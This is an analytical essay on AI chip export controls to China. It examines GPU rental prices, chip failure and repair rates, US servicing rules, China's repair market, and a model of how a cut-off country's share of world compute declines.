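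The rental price then began to rise, reaching $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand from AI agents and video generation, and to expensive memory, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon their purchases. Ornn's index rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 from an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. These indexes measure different kinds of rental, so they don't form a single price history, but all were well above the previous autumn's low.

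In Ornn's September figures, an hour of H100 time cost about half as much as an hour of B200 time. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so customers were paying slightly more per unit of 8-bit computing on the older chip. The H200 rented for $4.56 an hour, 39 per cent more than the H100, because customers pay extra for its additional memory.

Ornn found that A100 spot rents rose too, by 20 per cent between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised price for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Small movements in these medians are unreliable because the listings change from month to month, but the fall for the older chips is large.

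Resale prices are harder to find. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the price of used H100 cards fell from $40,000 in late 2023 to between $6,000 and $22,000. A price of $6,000 is hard to believe for a working card in 2026. At September's rent of $3.28 an hour and Zeoli's assumptions about use and running costs, a buyer would recover that amount in about four months, though they would also need a server for the card.

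In mainland China the increase was much steeper. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

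### Prices and a controlled country's share of compute

Rents for old chips rose even in countries free to buy whatever Nvidia could make, so rising prices alone do not show that export controls are working. Comparing price rises inside and outside China is more informative. H100 rents outside China rose by roughly 60 per cent from the contract low of October 2025 to the transaction index of October 2026, while the Chinese price of an H200 server tripled. The comparison is crude because it sets a rent against a purchase price, and the Chinese figure rests on one person's account. Still, a gap this large suggests that Chinese buyers could not get enough chips, legally or illegally, to bring their prices into line with the rest of the world.

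American controls and Chinese import policy both kept the price up. Washington had allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing was holding back large-scale imports while about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong. If Beijing changed its policy, the price could fall quickly even if the American rules stayed the same.

Prices also don't measure how many chips a country has. Suppose the price of a country's chips triples in a year when the country adds none and the world's stock doubles. The chips have appreciated as an investment, but their share of the world's stock has halved, so the country can train and run less AI compared with its rivals.

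High prices do affect the stock in one way, by giving owners a reason to repair old chips and keep them in service. If American owners who are short of power still scrap old chips sooner than Chinese owners do, China's share would fall slightly more slowly. The version of the delayed-effect claim in which stockpiled chips soon need replacing therefore depends on chips breaking down or losing software support.

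## Chip failures, repairs and the loss of vendor support

Owners who cannot buy new chips have good reason to keep using their old ones until they fail. Companies that train large models report hardware problems every few hours, but a restart resolves most of them and very few destroy a chip. The frequency of these problems is therefore a poor guide to how long a stockpile will last.

An interruption stops a job, but the same chip may resume it within minutes. A repairable fault takes a chip out of service until someone resets it or replaces a part. A permanent loss is a chip that nobody can repair or thinks worth repairing. Only permanent losses shrink a country's stock for good, so its retirement rate should exclude interruptions and repairable faults.

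The share of failures resolved by restarting on the same hardware varies a lot between operators. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming training after failures, gives figures of 22.7 per cent for 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73 per cent for a study of 256 GPUs. ByteDance often removes the suspect machine and restarts without it, which resolved 73.1 and 56.8 per cent of incidents in the two jobs described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). This is partly a precaution, since some of the removed machines turn out to be healthy.

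### What breaks in an AI server

An accelerator's processor and high-bandwidth memory come in one package. The surrounding board supplies power, and fast links connect the package to other accelerators and the rest of the server.

Memory problems are common. Heat, wear or a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit, and the chip corrects most such errors by itself. When it can't, an A100 or H100 replaces the faulty row with one of up to 512 spare rows after a reset. A chip that has used up its spares may need replacing. Repairers can't easily swap a memory stack because the stacks share a package with the processor, so the owner can lose the whole accelerator to one bad stack.

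*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. The most likely reason is that these H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s had 40, but both had the same number of spare rows to replace faulty ones. Eight attempted replacements failed on the H100s in 146 days, and none failed on the A100s in 895 days. The H20, the chip that China bought legally in the largest numbers, also has 96 gigabytes of memory according to Nvidia's specifications, so it may be prone to memory errors too.

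The A100s had more trouble with other components. Their small control processors stopped responding thousands of times, and the links between chips produced 1,922 errors. Operators could clear these faults with a reset or a reboot, although one reboot kept a server out of use for 23 hours while other jobs finished. A server can also stop detecting a chip when repeated heating and cooling loosens a connection.

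Power supplies and cooling rarely stop a job. They are also ordinary industrial parts, which a Chinese owner can buy at home.

Some faults only slow a chip down. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, describes servers that operators repeatedly left out of training because these servers slowed down the others. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. A tally in H100-equivalents would still count such a server at full capacity.

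### What the published fleets show

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. In the full breakdown, which Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, reproduces on his website, 148 were due to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Those 220 faults imply a yearly rate of

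220 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. It is tempting to read this as the share of chips that die each year, but it is much too high for that. Meta was counting interruptions, and many of the chips involved may have worked again after a reset. The same bad machine can also appear in the count several times. In a later Meta job, 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors came from only seven servers.

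New clusters also have more faults until their operators have found the defective machines. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that vivo, the Chinese phone maker that develops the BlueLM models, cut its cluster's daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by dealing with recurring problems and excluding weak machines in advance. On the other hand, a 54-day run on new chips does not show how chips wear in their fifth year, and it misses faults that operators find between jobs.

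Meta's own rate has since fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the processors and their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight GPUs per server, the rate of interruptions from these faults is about 3.3 per cent per chip per year. Faulty processors had dropped from first to fourth among the causes of interruptions. Meta credits this to fixing specific problems and quickly isolating faulty GPUs. Isolating a GPU reduces interruptions but does not repair the chip, so permanent losses may have fallen by less than interruptions.

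The Delta study is more useful for estimating permanent losses because it counts the chips the operators replaced. They replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips would no longer start, and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. That is about 0.4 per cent of the A100s and 0.8 per cent of the H100s a year. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors over the 895 days, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

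| Fleet | What the operators counted | Yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 3.3% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPU errors | 13% |
| Delta, 448 A100s | Chips replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Chips replaced | 0.8% |

Lablup's 13 per cent is the highest rate in the table, but it comes from only ten errors in 55 days. Nvidia's standard remedy for each was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server.

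Delta's figures are uncertain too. So few chips were replaced that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, and a company that trains models around the clock would put more wear on its chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared two of Meta's A100 clusters, which had the same design but suffered 6.5 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days. Meta swapped out GPUs about three times as often in the cluster with more failures, possibly because its jobs were more demanding. Interruptions therefore seem fairly useful for telling which fleet is losing more chips, but not for estimating how many it is losing.

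IBM's experience was worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware failures, cites IBM's figure of 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failing per month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, IBM would have lost 22 to 46 per cent of its equipment within a year at that rate. The figure covers more than accelerators, but it suggests that a low loss rate can depend heavily on the vendor.

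There is much less public evidence on Huawei's Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, found that under sustained load the chips intermittently reported execution errors that crashed the program and forced a restart. One error message indicated that an instruction had tried to use an out-of-range memory address, which could easily be a software bug. Such faults waste time, but they don't show how many Ascend chips fail permanently.

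A well-run fleet with vendor support probably loses about 1 to 3 per cent of its chips permanently each year, at least for the first few years.

### How fast a fleet shrinks

If a fleet loses a constant fraction r of its remaining chips each year and gains none, the fraction left after t years is

(1 − r)^t

| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
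|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| 9% | 91% | 83% | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% | 44% |

A fleet that loses 3 per cent of its chips a year takes almost 23 years to halve. At 9 per cent it takes a little over seven years, and at 15 per cent just over four. A stockpile that loses 3 per cent a year will therefore be obsolete long before it wears out, while one that loses 15 per cent will have shrunk by about half by around the time it reaches the median frontier lifespan.

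The failure rate of a real fleet changes as its chips age. Defective chips fail early, and most of the others run for years before wearing out. A fleet that lost 3 per cent of its chips a year for three years and then 15 per cent a year for two would have 66 per cent left after five years. The oldest A100s are only now reaching the age at which such a rise in failures might appear, and the published studies mostly cover younger chips.

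### What an owner loses without the vendor

Replacement under warranty is the most valuable support a vendor provides after a sale. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a defective GPU during that time, according to people in the trade quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. An owner whose failed chip is replaced loses capacity only while waiting for the new one.

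Even without the export controls, the warranties on many Nvidia chips in China would have expired by now. A three-year warranty on an A100 bought just before the ban of August 2022 would have ended in August 2025, and one on the last legally sold H800s would end in October 2026. Because of the controls, owners of these chips lose any replacements they would have received under warranty, and the option of paid repairs from Nvidia or its partners afterwards. Owners of the H20s that arrived in early 2025 have more to lose, because those chips would have been under warranty until 2028.

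Vendors also supply firmware, which runs on the chip itself, and drivers, which let the server's operating system use the chip. Updates to both can make the hardware more reliable. At Meta, a driver update fixed a spate of faults in the A100's control processor, and Cui and colleagues think that better drivers helped make Delta's H100s more reliable. An owner who can't get updates misses such improvements, although most of the serious bugs in a chip's software are found in its first few years.

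Nvidia eventually stops supporting old chips in every country. Most AI programs for its chips rely on Nvidia's CUDA software. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, a 2017 design. Microsoft was preparing to retire its V100 machines at about the same time. If the A100 and H800 also get eight years of support, it will end around 2028 for the A100 and around 2030 for the H800.

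An old chip keeps working after Nvidia ends support for it. Its owner can keep the last version of CUDA that supports the chip, and existing programs will run as before. New programs are harder to run because AI libraries gradually drop old versions of CUDA, and new models often depend on new libraries. A company with good engineers can adapt the programs itself, but a university laboratory or a small firm may be unable to run the model it wants on its A100s, even if the chips work perfectly.

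### What American law allows

The law treats grandfathered chips very differently from chips that someone exported in violation of the controls.

Owners of legally exported equipment have a narrow route to spare parts. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to seek a licence unless they can use one of the exceptions in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the Export Administration Regulations. A correction in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* confirms that this section refers to License Exception RPL, which covers replacement parts. The exception lets a supplier replace a defective part in a legally exported machine with an equivalent one. It does not allow suppliers to ship extra parts for future use or parts that improve the machine, and they generally can't use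 it for organisations on the Entity List, the American government's list of restricted foreign buyers.

Under an exception in the regulations, a Chinese company with a legally bought A100 server might get a failed board replaced without a licence, but owners seem to benefit little from this. BNN Bloomberg states that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and independent workshops there repair A100s as well as H100s. The age of the A100s may be part of the reason, since the exception does not require a vendor to keep making boards for a chip from 2020.

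Software follows different rules. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a foreign person who had legally received controlled technology or source code before the new rules could keep using it without a new licence, but would need authorisation to receive anything different. That guidance concerned engineering knowledge and source code, whereas Nvidia offers ordinary drivers for public download as finished programs. The software categories in the chip rules mainly cover tools for developing and making chips.

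Chips exported in violation of the export regulations fall under General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in goods when they know that someone has broken those regulations in connection with them. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, the prohibition covers a broad range of activities and applies to foreigners as well as Americans. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, lists using, selling, transferring, financing and servicing among the covered activities, and adds that the usual licence exceptions do not lift the prohibition, which requires a separate waiver.

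Both firms were writing about Huawei's Ascend chips, which BIS suspected in 2025 had been made in breach of American rules. The same prohibition applies to smuggled H100s, so Nvidia cannot use the spare-parts exception to repair them, and any company that knowingly services them risks American penalties. In China, however, it is legal to buy, sell and repair Nvidia chips, even smuggled ones.

The guidance of May 2026 confirmed that exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad need a licence, but made a limited concession for chips already installed there. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, Hogan Lovells interprets the concession as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. It applies only to "bona fide operators", a term BIS did not define (Holland & Knight, 2026). It lasts only "until further notice" and does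 not authorise shipments of new parts.

### The Chinese repair market

By July 2025 about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to two such companies in Shenzhen. They worked mostly on H100s, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China, but also on A100s and other models. One of the Shenzhen companies had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon handling up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and could fix up to 200 a month.

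The work included testing software, repairing fans, tracing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. A workshop that can't order a processor from Nvidia has to take one from another accelerator, most obviously from a board that is beyond repair. If a workshop scraps one faulty chip for every three it repairs, a quarter of the faulty chips it receives are still permanently lost.

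The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. A server with eight H20s cost more than 1 million yuan at the time, or over 125,000 yuan per chip. By October 2026, sellers were asking more than 750,000 yuan for each H200 in a server, so a 20,000-yuan repair cost less than 3 per cent of the price of a replacement. Even at American rental rates, an A100 that earns about $0.90 an hour above its running costs would pay for a $2,800 repair in a little over four months.

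Customers were evidently willing to pay these prices to have individual chips repaired, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's position. A spokesperson said that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need, and called using restricted products without it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has commercial and legal reasons to say this, but it may be right about very large clusters, where engineers have to track down faults across thousands of chips.

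The size of the repair market gives a rough check on failure rates. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* estimated that the trade could repair 72,000 chips a year if all twelve companies matched the output of the larger of the two in Shenzhen. If only the two Shenzhen companies were busy, the total would be 8,400. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had bought about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s, and that smugglers had brought in perhaps another 140,000 chips by the end of 2024, mostly H100s and H200s. The workshops could therefore repair between 1.5 and 12.5 per cent of these chips a year. The lower end is more likely, because both companies gave their maximum output and the other ten may be smaller. Owners may also repair chips themselves without outsiders knowing.

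People in the trade also said that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If that were typical, between 115,000 and 288,000 of these chips would need repair each year, far more than the workshops could handle. On Delta, more than 99 per cent of the A100s ran for almost two and a half years without needing replacement. The repairers see only the chips that break, and they profit when owners expect breakdowns. They are more believable when they say that failure rates were rising among chips that had run around the clock for years. This is one of the few public signs of wear in the Chinese stock.

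### Do chips in China die sooner?

Losing Nvidia's support shortens the lives of chips in China, because some faults that Nvidia would fix become permanent. But Chinese owners who can't buy replacements will pay to repair chips that an American cloud company might scrap.

The balance depends on how often serious faults occur and how many of them local workshops can fix:

permanent loss rate = serious fault rate × (1 − share repaired)

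Suppose 9 per cent of chips develop a serious fault each year, a pessimistic reading of the Llama 3 data. If workshops repair half of them, the fleet loses 4.5 per cent a year and still has 79 per cent of its chips after five years. If they repair three quarters, it loses 2.25 per cent a year and has 89 per cent left. A loss of 15 per cent a year would require a much higher fault rate than most published fleet data suggest, and workshops that fail at most of their repairs. An annual loss of 2 to 5 per cent seems a reasonable guess for Chinese owners, somewhat worse than for a fleet with full vendor support.

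At 5 per cent a year, breakdowns would remove about 14 per cent of stockpiled chips in three years. That is too slow to support the version of the delayed-effect claim in which the chips soon need replacing. The owner would notice the loss, but growth in the rest of the world's stock matters far more over such a short period.

Failures harm large training runs more than one would expect from these percentages, because one bad chip can stop all the others. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training. Their method lets the rest of the cluster keep training while one part recovers, which raises this share to 80 per cent. If ageing doubled each chip's failure rate, a job on 50,000 GPUs would also fail every 18 minutes. An old fleet may therefore become poorly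 suited to training frontier models while nearly all of its chips still work.

Chip failures also affect estimates of China's compute. ChinaTalk estimated about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, by adding up purchases without subtracting chips that had burnt out. The table estimates these losses as of spring 2026, using rough average ages for each group of chips. It leaves out about 1 million H100e of rented capacity because foreign data centre operators can usually replace chips that break.

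| Chips in China | H100e acquired | Assumed average age (years) | Lost at 3% a year | Lost at 9% a year | Lost at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and AMD's MI250X | 63,000 | 4.5 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | 3 | 14,000 | 38,000 | 60,000 |
| H20 and AMD's MI308X | 245,000 | 1.5 | 11,000 | 32,000 | 53,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1 | 14,000 | 41,000 | 68,000 |
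| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 1 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 136,000 |
| Total | 1,819,000 | | 73,000 | 214,000 | 349,000 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

If 3 per cent of chips fail each year, ChinaTalk's count is too high by about 2.6 per cent. Even at 15 per cent a year, it is too high by only about an eighth, because most of the chips are so new. Uncertainty about smuggling and rented chips matters much more than breakdowns, since ChinaTalk's range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The error will grow as the chips age. At 3 per cent a year, they would lose roughly another 100,000 H100e by spring 2028.

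Chip failures affect the estimate of China's share of the world's compute even less. ChinaTalk compares its figure for China with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have supplied 20 million H100e in total, which presumably also includes dead chips. If chips elsewhere fail at about the same rate, the two errors largely cancel out.

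## How a country's share of world compute falls after a cutoff

Growth in the rest of the world's compute reduces a cut-off country's share much faster than breakdowns of its own chips do. A short equation shows how fast the share falls and when it stops falling.

### How new chips dilute a share

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute in working order and one country owns 150 of them, a 15 per cent share of the stock. In one week the world installs 20 new units. The country would need 15 per cent of these, or 3 units, to hold its share. An export control blocks most of its purchases, so it gets only 3 per cent, or 0.6 units. It is 2.4 units short in a world stock of about 1,000, so its share falls by about 0.24 percentage points that week.

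The same reasoning works with letters. Let s be the country's stock share, f its flow share and T the turnover rate. The country needs a fraction s of all new capacity to hold its position and receives a fraction f. New capacity arrives at T times the world's stock per year, so

change in s per year = T × (f − s)

A country's share of world compute falls as long as its share of newly added compute (f) is below its share of existing compute (s). It falls faster when the gap between f and s is wide and when the world is adding compute quickly.

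T is a rate at a given moment, so it can change during a year. If the world doubles its stock over a year by adding the same amount each month, T falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A country that buys nothing that year loses half its share, whereas it would lose almost two thirds if T stayed at 1.0.

Retirement does not appear in the equation, because if every country lost the same fraction of its chips, say a tenth, their shares would not change. Retirement still affects shares indirectly. It shrinks the existing stock, which makes each delivery of new chips a larger fraction of the total.

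This effect is part of T. New chips first have to replace the fraction d of the stock that retires each year, and the rest make the stock grow at a rate g. Therefore

T = g + d

The formula assumes the stock grows at the same rate as the yearly additions, which is roughly true once additions have grown steadily for about two years. Chips arrive throughout the year, so g is a continuous rate, equal to the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 2.5 times a year, g is about 0.92.

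### Growth matters more than wear

In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It grew faster in 2023, by a factor of roughly 6 a year, which Epoch AI links to the surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs that growth has slowed further since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

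Two earlier Epoch AI estimates of growth in the total stock are higher, at 3.3 times a year since 2022 and, in a May 2026 analysis, 3.4 times. These figures don't necessarily conflict with You's, because a stock that is catching up with a surge in sales grows faster than sales for a while. Li's more recent figure for one year's growth in the stock, 2.6 times, is close to 2.5.

A reasonable round figure for the annual retirement rate, d, is 0.10. This is higher than most measured failure rates because it also allows for working chips that their owners switch off. It could be too low, since Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts between three and six years, and an average life of three years would make d about 0.33.

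The gap between s and f halves every 0.693 ÷ T years. The table shows this halving time for different combinations of growth and retirement.

| Retirement rate (d) | Additions grow 2.5 times a year | Additions grow 1.3 times a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.8 months | 2.4 years | 23 years |
| 0.10 | 8.2 months | 1.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.33 | 6.7 months | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

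At the current rate of growth in world compute, how long chips last makes little difference. Raising the retirement rate from 3 to 33 per cent shortens the time it takes the country's share to halve by only about two months. With a retirement rate of 10 per cent, slowing growth from 2.5 to 1.3 times a year lengthens that time from 8 months to almost two years. Retirement becomes the main influence only when the world stops increasing its purchases.

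Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

Growth of 2.5 times a year probably can't last long. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet passed $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders to pay for this spending.

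Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to require about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of about $1.3 trillion a year. The five companies' 2026 figure covers more than American data centres, so the two are not strictly comparable, but an average so close to it suggests that spending is unlikely to keep doubling. If spending levelled off, the compute added worldwide each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, and the middle column of the table would be a better guide than the first.

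A slowdown in sales would lower the turnover rate, T, only gradually. Suppose growth in annual additions suddenly dropped from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year. Deliveries would still be large compared with the existing stock, so T would fall from 1.02 to about 0.66 after one year and 0.53 after two, and eventually approach 0.36. A country cut off just before a slowdown would therefore still lose share quickly at first.

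### An illustration: from 15 per cent to 3 per cent

Suppose a country holds 15 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute when an export control cuts its share of new compute to 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and not an estimate for China, although Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's China-specific chips made up about 15 per cent of the company's sales while they were legal to export.

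If T and f stay constant, the share after t years is

s(t) = f + (s₀ − f) × e^(−T × t)

where s₀ is the starting share. The last term, e^(−T × t), is the fraction of the world's current stock that was already there at the cutoff. With T at 1.02, that fraction is 36 per cent after one year. The country owns 15 per cent of this older part and 3 per cent of the newer 64 per cent, which gives

0.36 × 15% + 0.64 × 3% ≈ 7.3%

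The third column of the table continues this calculation. The last two columns show a second case, in which growing domestic production raises the flow share by 35 per cent a year.

| Years after cutoff | World stock older than the cutoff | Stock share if flow share stays at 3% | Flow share if it rises 35% a year | Stock share in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
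| 1 | 36% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2% | 3.2% | 10.0% | 7.9% |

With a fixed flow share, the country's share of world compute falls by 7.7 percentage points in the first year, 2.8 in the second and 1.0 in the third. It falls by almost five points in the first six months. If world additions grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the share would fall more gradually, to 11.4, 8.8 and 7.1 per cent after one, two and three years.

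Dilution counts against the claim that chip controls take years to work, because it begins at once and is fastest at the start, when the gap between the country's stock share (s) and flow share (f) is widest. At the current rate of growth, a control that actually cut the flow share from 15 to 3 per cent would halve the stock share within about a year.

If the share does not fall that quickly, the control has probably not cut the country's share of new chips by that much. For example, under the first American rule on China, Chinese companies kept buying A800s and H800s legally until October 2023. Separately, a country's compute can fall well before its models get worse relative to its rivals'.

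### When the share is lowest

If the flow share stays at 3 per cent, the stock share keeps falling towards 3 per cent and never turns around. A lowest-share date requires the flow share to recover. In the equation, s stops falling when T × (f − s) is zero, so the condition is

s = f

Each delivery of new chips lowers the country's share of world compute as long as its fraction of those chips is smaller than its share of existing ones. If its fraction of new chips later rises, its share stops falling when the two are equal and grows once that fraction is larger.

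In the second case in the table, the country's flow share and its share of world compute meet after about 2.2 years, at about 5.8 per cent. By then the flow share has almost doubled from its low of 3 per cent. Someone who tracked only the country's chip production would have seen more than two years of recovery while its share of world compute was still falling.

When f rises at a steady continuous rate k from a starting value f₀, the lowest-share date is

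t = ln[1 + (1 + T ÷ k) × (s₀ ÷ f₀ − 1)] ÷ (T + k)

If a country's flow share rises 35 per cent a year, k is about 0.30. The date when its share of world compute reaches its lowest point depends on the ratio of s₀ to f₀, so it would be the same for a fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent as for a fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent.

A flow share that rises 35 per cent a year is a demanding assumption. Because the world's additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, the country's new supply would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. If it grew only 35 per cent a year, the country's flow share would shrink by almost half each year and its stock share would keep falling.

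Keeping up by producing more chips is even harder when designs elsewhere are improving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces AI chips for Google, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. A country that made 65 per cent more of an unchanged chip over the same period would have fallen behind.

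Slower growth in the rest of the world can make a country's share of world compute reach its lowest point either earlier or later. Suppose the compute added worldwide each year grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year. If the country's share of those additions still rises 35 per cent a year, its share of the total stock is lowest after almost three and a half years, at 8.4 per cent. But if its own supply keeps growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, its share of additions rises much faster, and its share of the stock is lowest after only 1.4 years, at 11.7 per cent. A forecast of the date therefore needs to account for both the country's own chip production and other countries' purchases.

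The low point in the country's share may be hard to recognise at the time. In the 2.2-year example, the stock share stays between 5.8 and 6.4 per cent from a year and a half after the cutoff until the end of the third year. This movement is much smaller than the uncertainty in chip estimates, as Epoch AI says the 90 per cent ranges around most of its own span a factor of about two. Comparing f with s is more useful, because the gap between them is wide for most of the period and shows whether the share is falling or rising.

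### If the country's chips retire sooner

The equation so far assumes that chips retire at the same rate everywhere. If the controlled country retires an extra fraction x of its chips each year compared with the world as a whole, the equation becomes

change in s per year = T × (f − s) − x × s

Suppose the share of its chips that the country loses each year is 10 percentage points higher than the world's. If it starts with 15 per cent of the world's stock, the extra losses at first reduce its share by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points a year, while dilution reduces it by about 12. With the extra losses, its share is 6.7 per cent after one year instead of 7.3, and 3.2 per cent after three years instead of 3.6.

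Ten points is probably too large a difference for China. Based on the available failure data, the loss of vendor support might add about two points, which would initially reduce China's share of world compute by 0.3 points a year. The difference could even be negative if American companies scrap working chips sooner than Chinese companies do.

Extra retirement also changes when the country's share is lowest. The country has to replace its additional losses before its share can rise, so its share is lowest when f = s × (1 + x ÷ T). If x is 0.10, f has to be about 10 per cent higher than s when world additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and about 28 per cent higher when they grow by a factor of 1.3.

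Assuming a constant retirement rate leaves out one way a cutoff can raise x. A country that gets no new chips has an ageing stock, while most chips elsewhere are young. Suppose every chip works for exactly five years and then fails. If additions to the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the world would lose less than 1 per cent of its stock annually, because few of its chips would be five years old. The cut-off country would lose all its chips within five years of the cutoff.

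The failure of the country's last stockpiled chips would barely change its share of world compute, although its researchers would certainly notice the loss. After five years the world's stock would be almost 100 times as large, so a stockpile that started at 15 per cent of the total would make up at most 0.15 per cent just before the last chips failed.

### Share, ratio and absolute amount

The next table shows a single batch of chips in a country that receives no more. The batch starts as 15 per cent of the world's stock, which is 100 units at the start and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Chips retire at a rate of 0.10.

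| Years | Units of the batch still working | World stock | Batch's share | Other countries' units per unit of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 100 | 15% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 250 | 5.4% | 17 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 625 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1,563 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 3,906 | 0.3% | 390 |

After four years, about 67 per cent of the batch still works, but the world's stock has grown 39-fold, so the owner's share of world compute has fallen by more than 98 per cent.

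Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China add up to about 155,000 H100e. That was nearly 10 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million H100e of all tracked chips sold worldwide by the end of 2023. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100e. By then the A800s and H800s made up about 1 per cent, even if every one of them still worked.

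The starting figure of 10 per cent is too high because the tracked total leaves out chips sold before 2022 and, for some designers, chips sold before 2024. The final figure is more reliable because those older chips would add little to a total of 15 million. At a retirement rate of 0.10 a year, 18 per cent of the batch would have stopped working after two years, and its final share would have been about 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

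A country's share of world compute can also be misleading when the aim is to compare two countries. Suppose the controlled country has 15 units of compute, its rival has 60 and all other countries have 25. If the others add 100 units in a year while the two rivals add none, the controlled country's share of the world total falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent, but it still has a quarter as much compute as its rival. The main equation also works for this ratio, with the rival's stock and additions in place of the world's.

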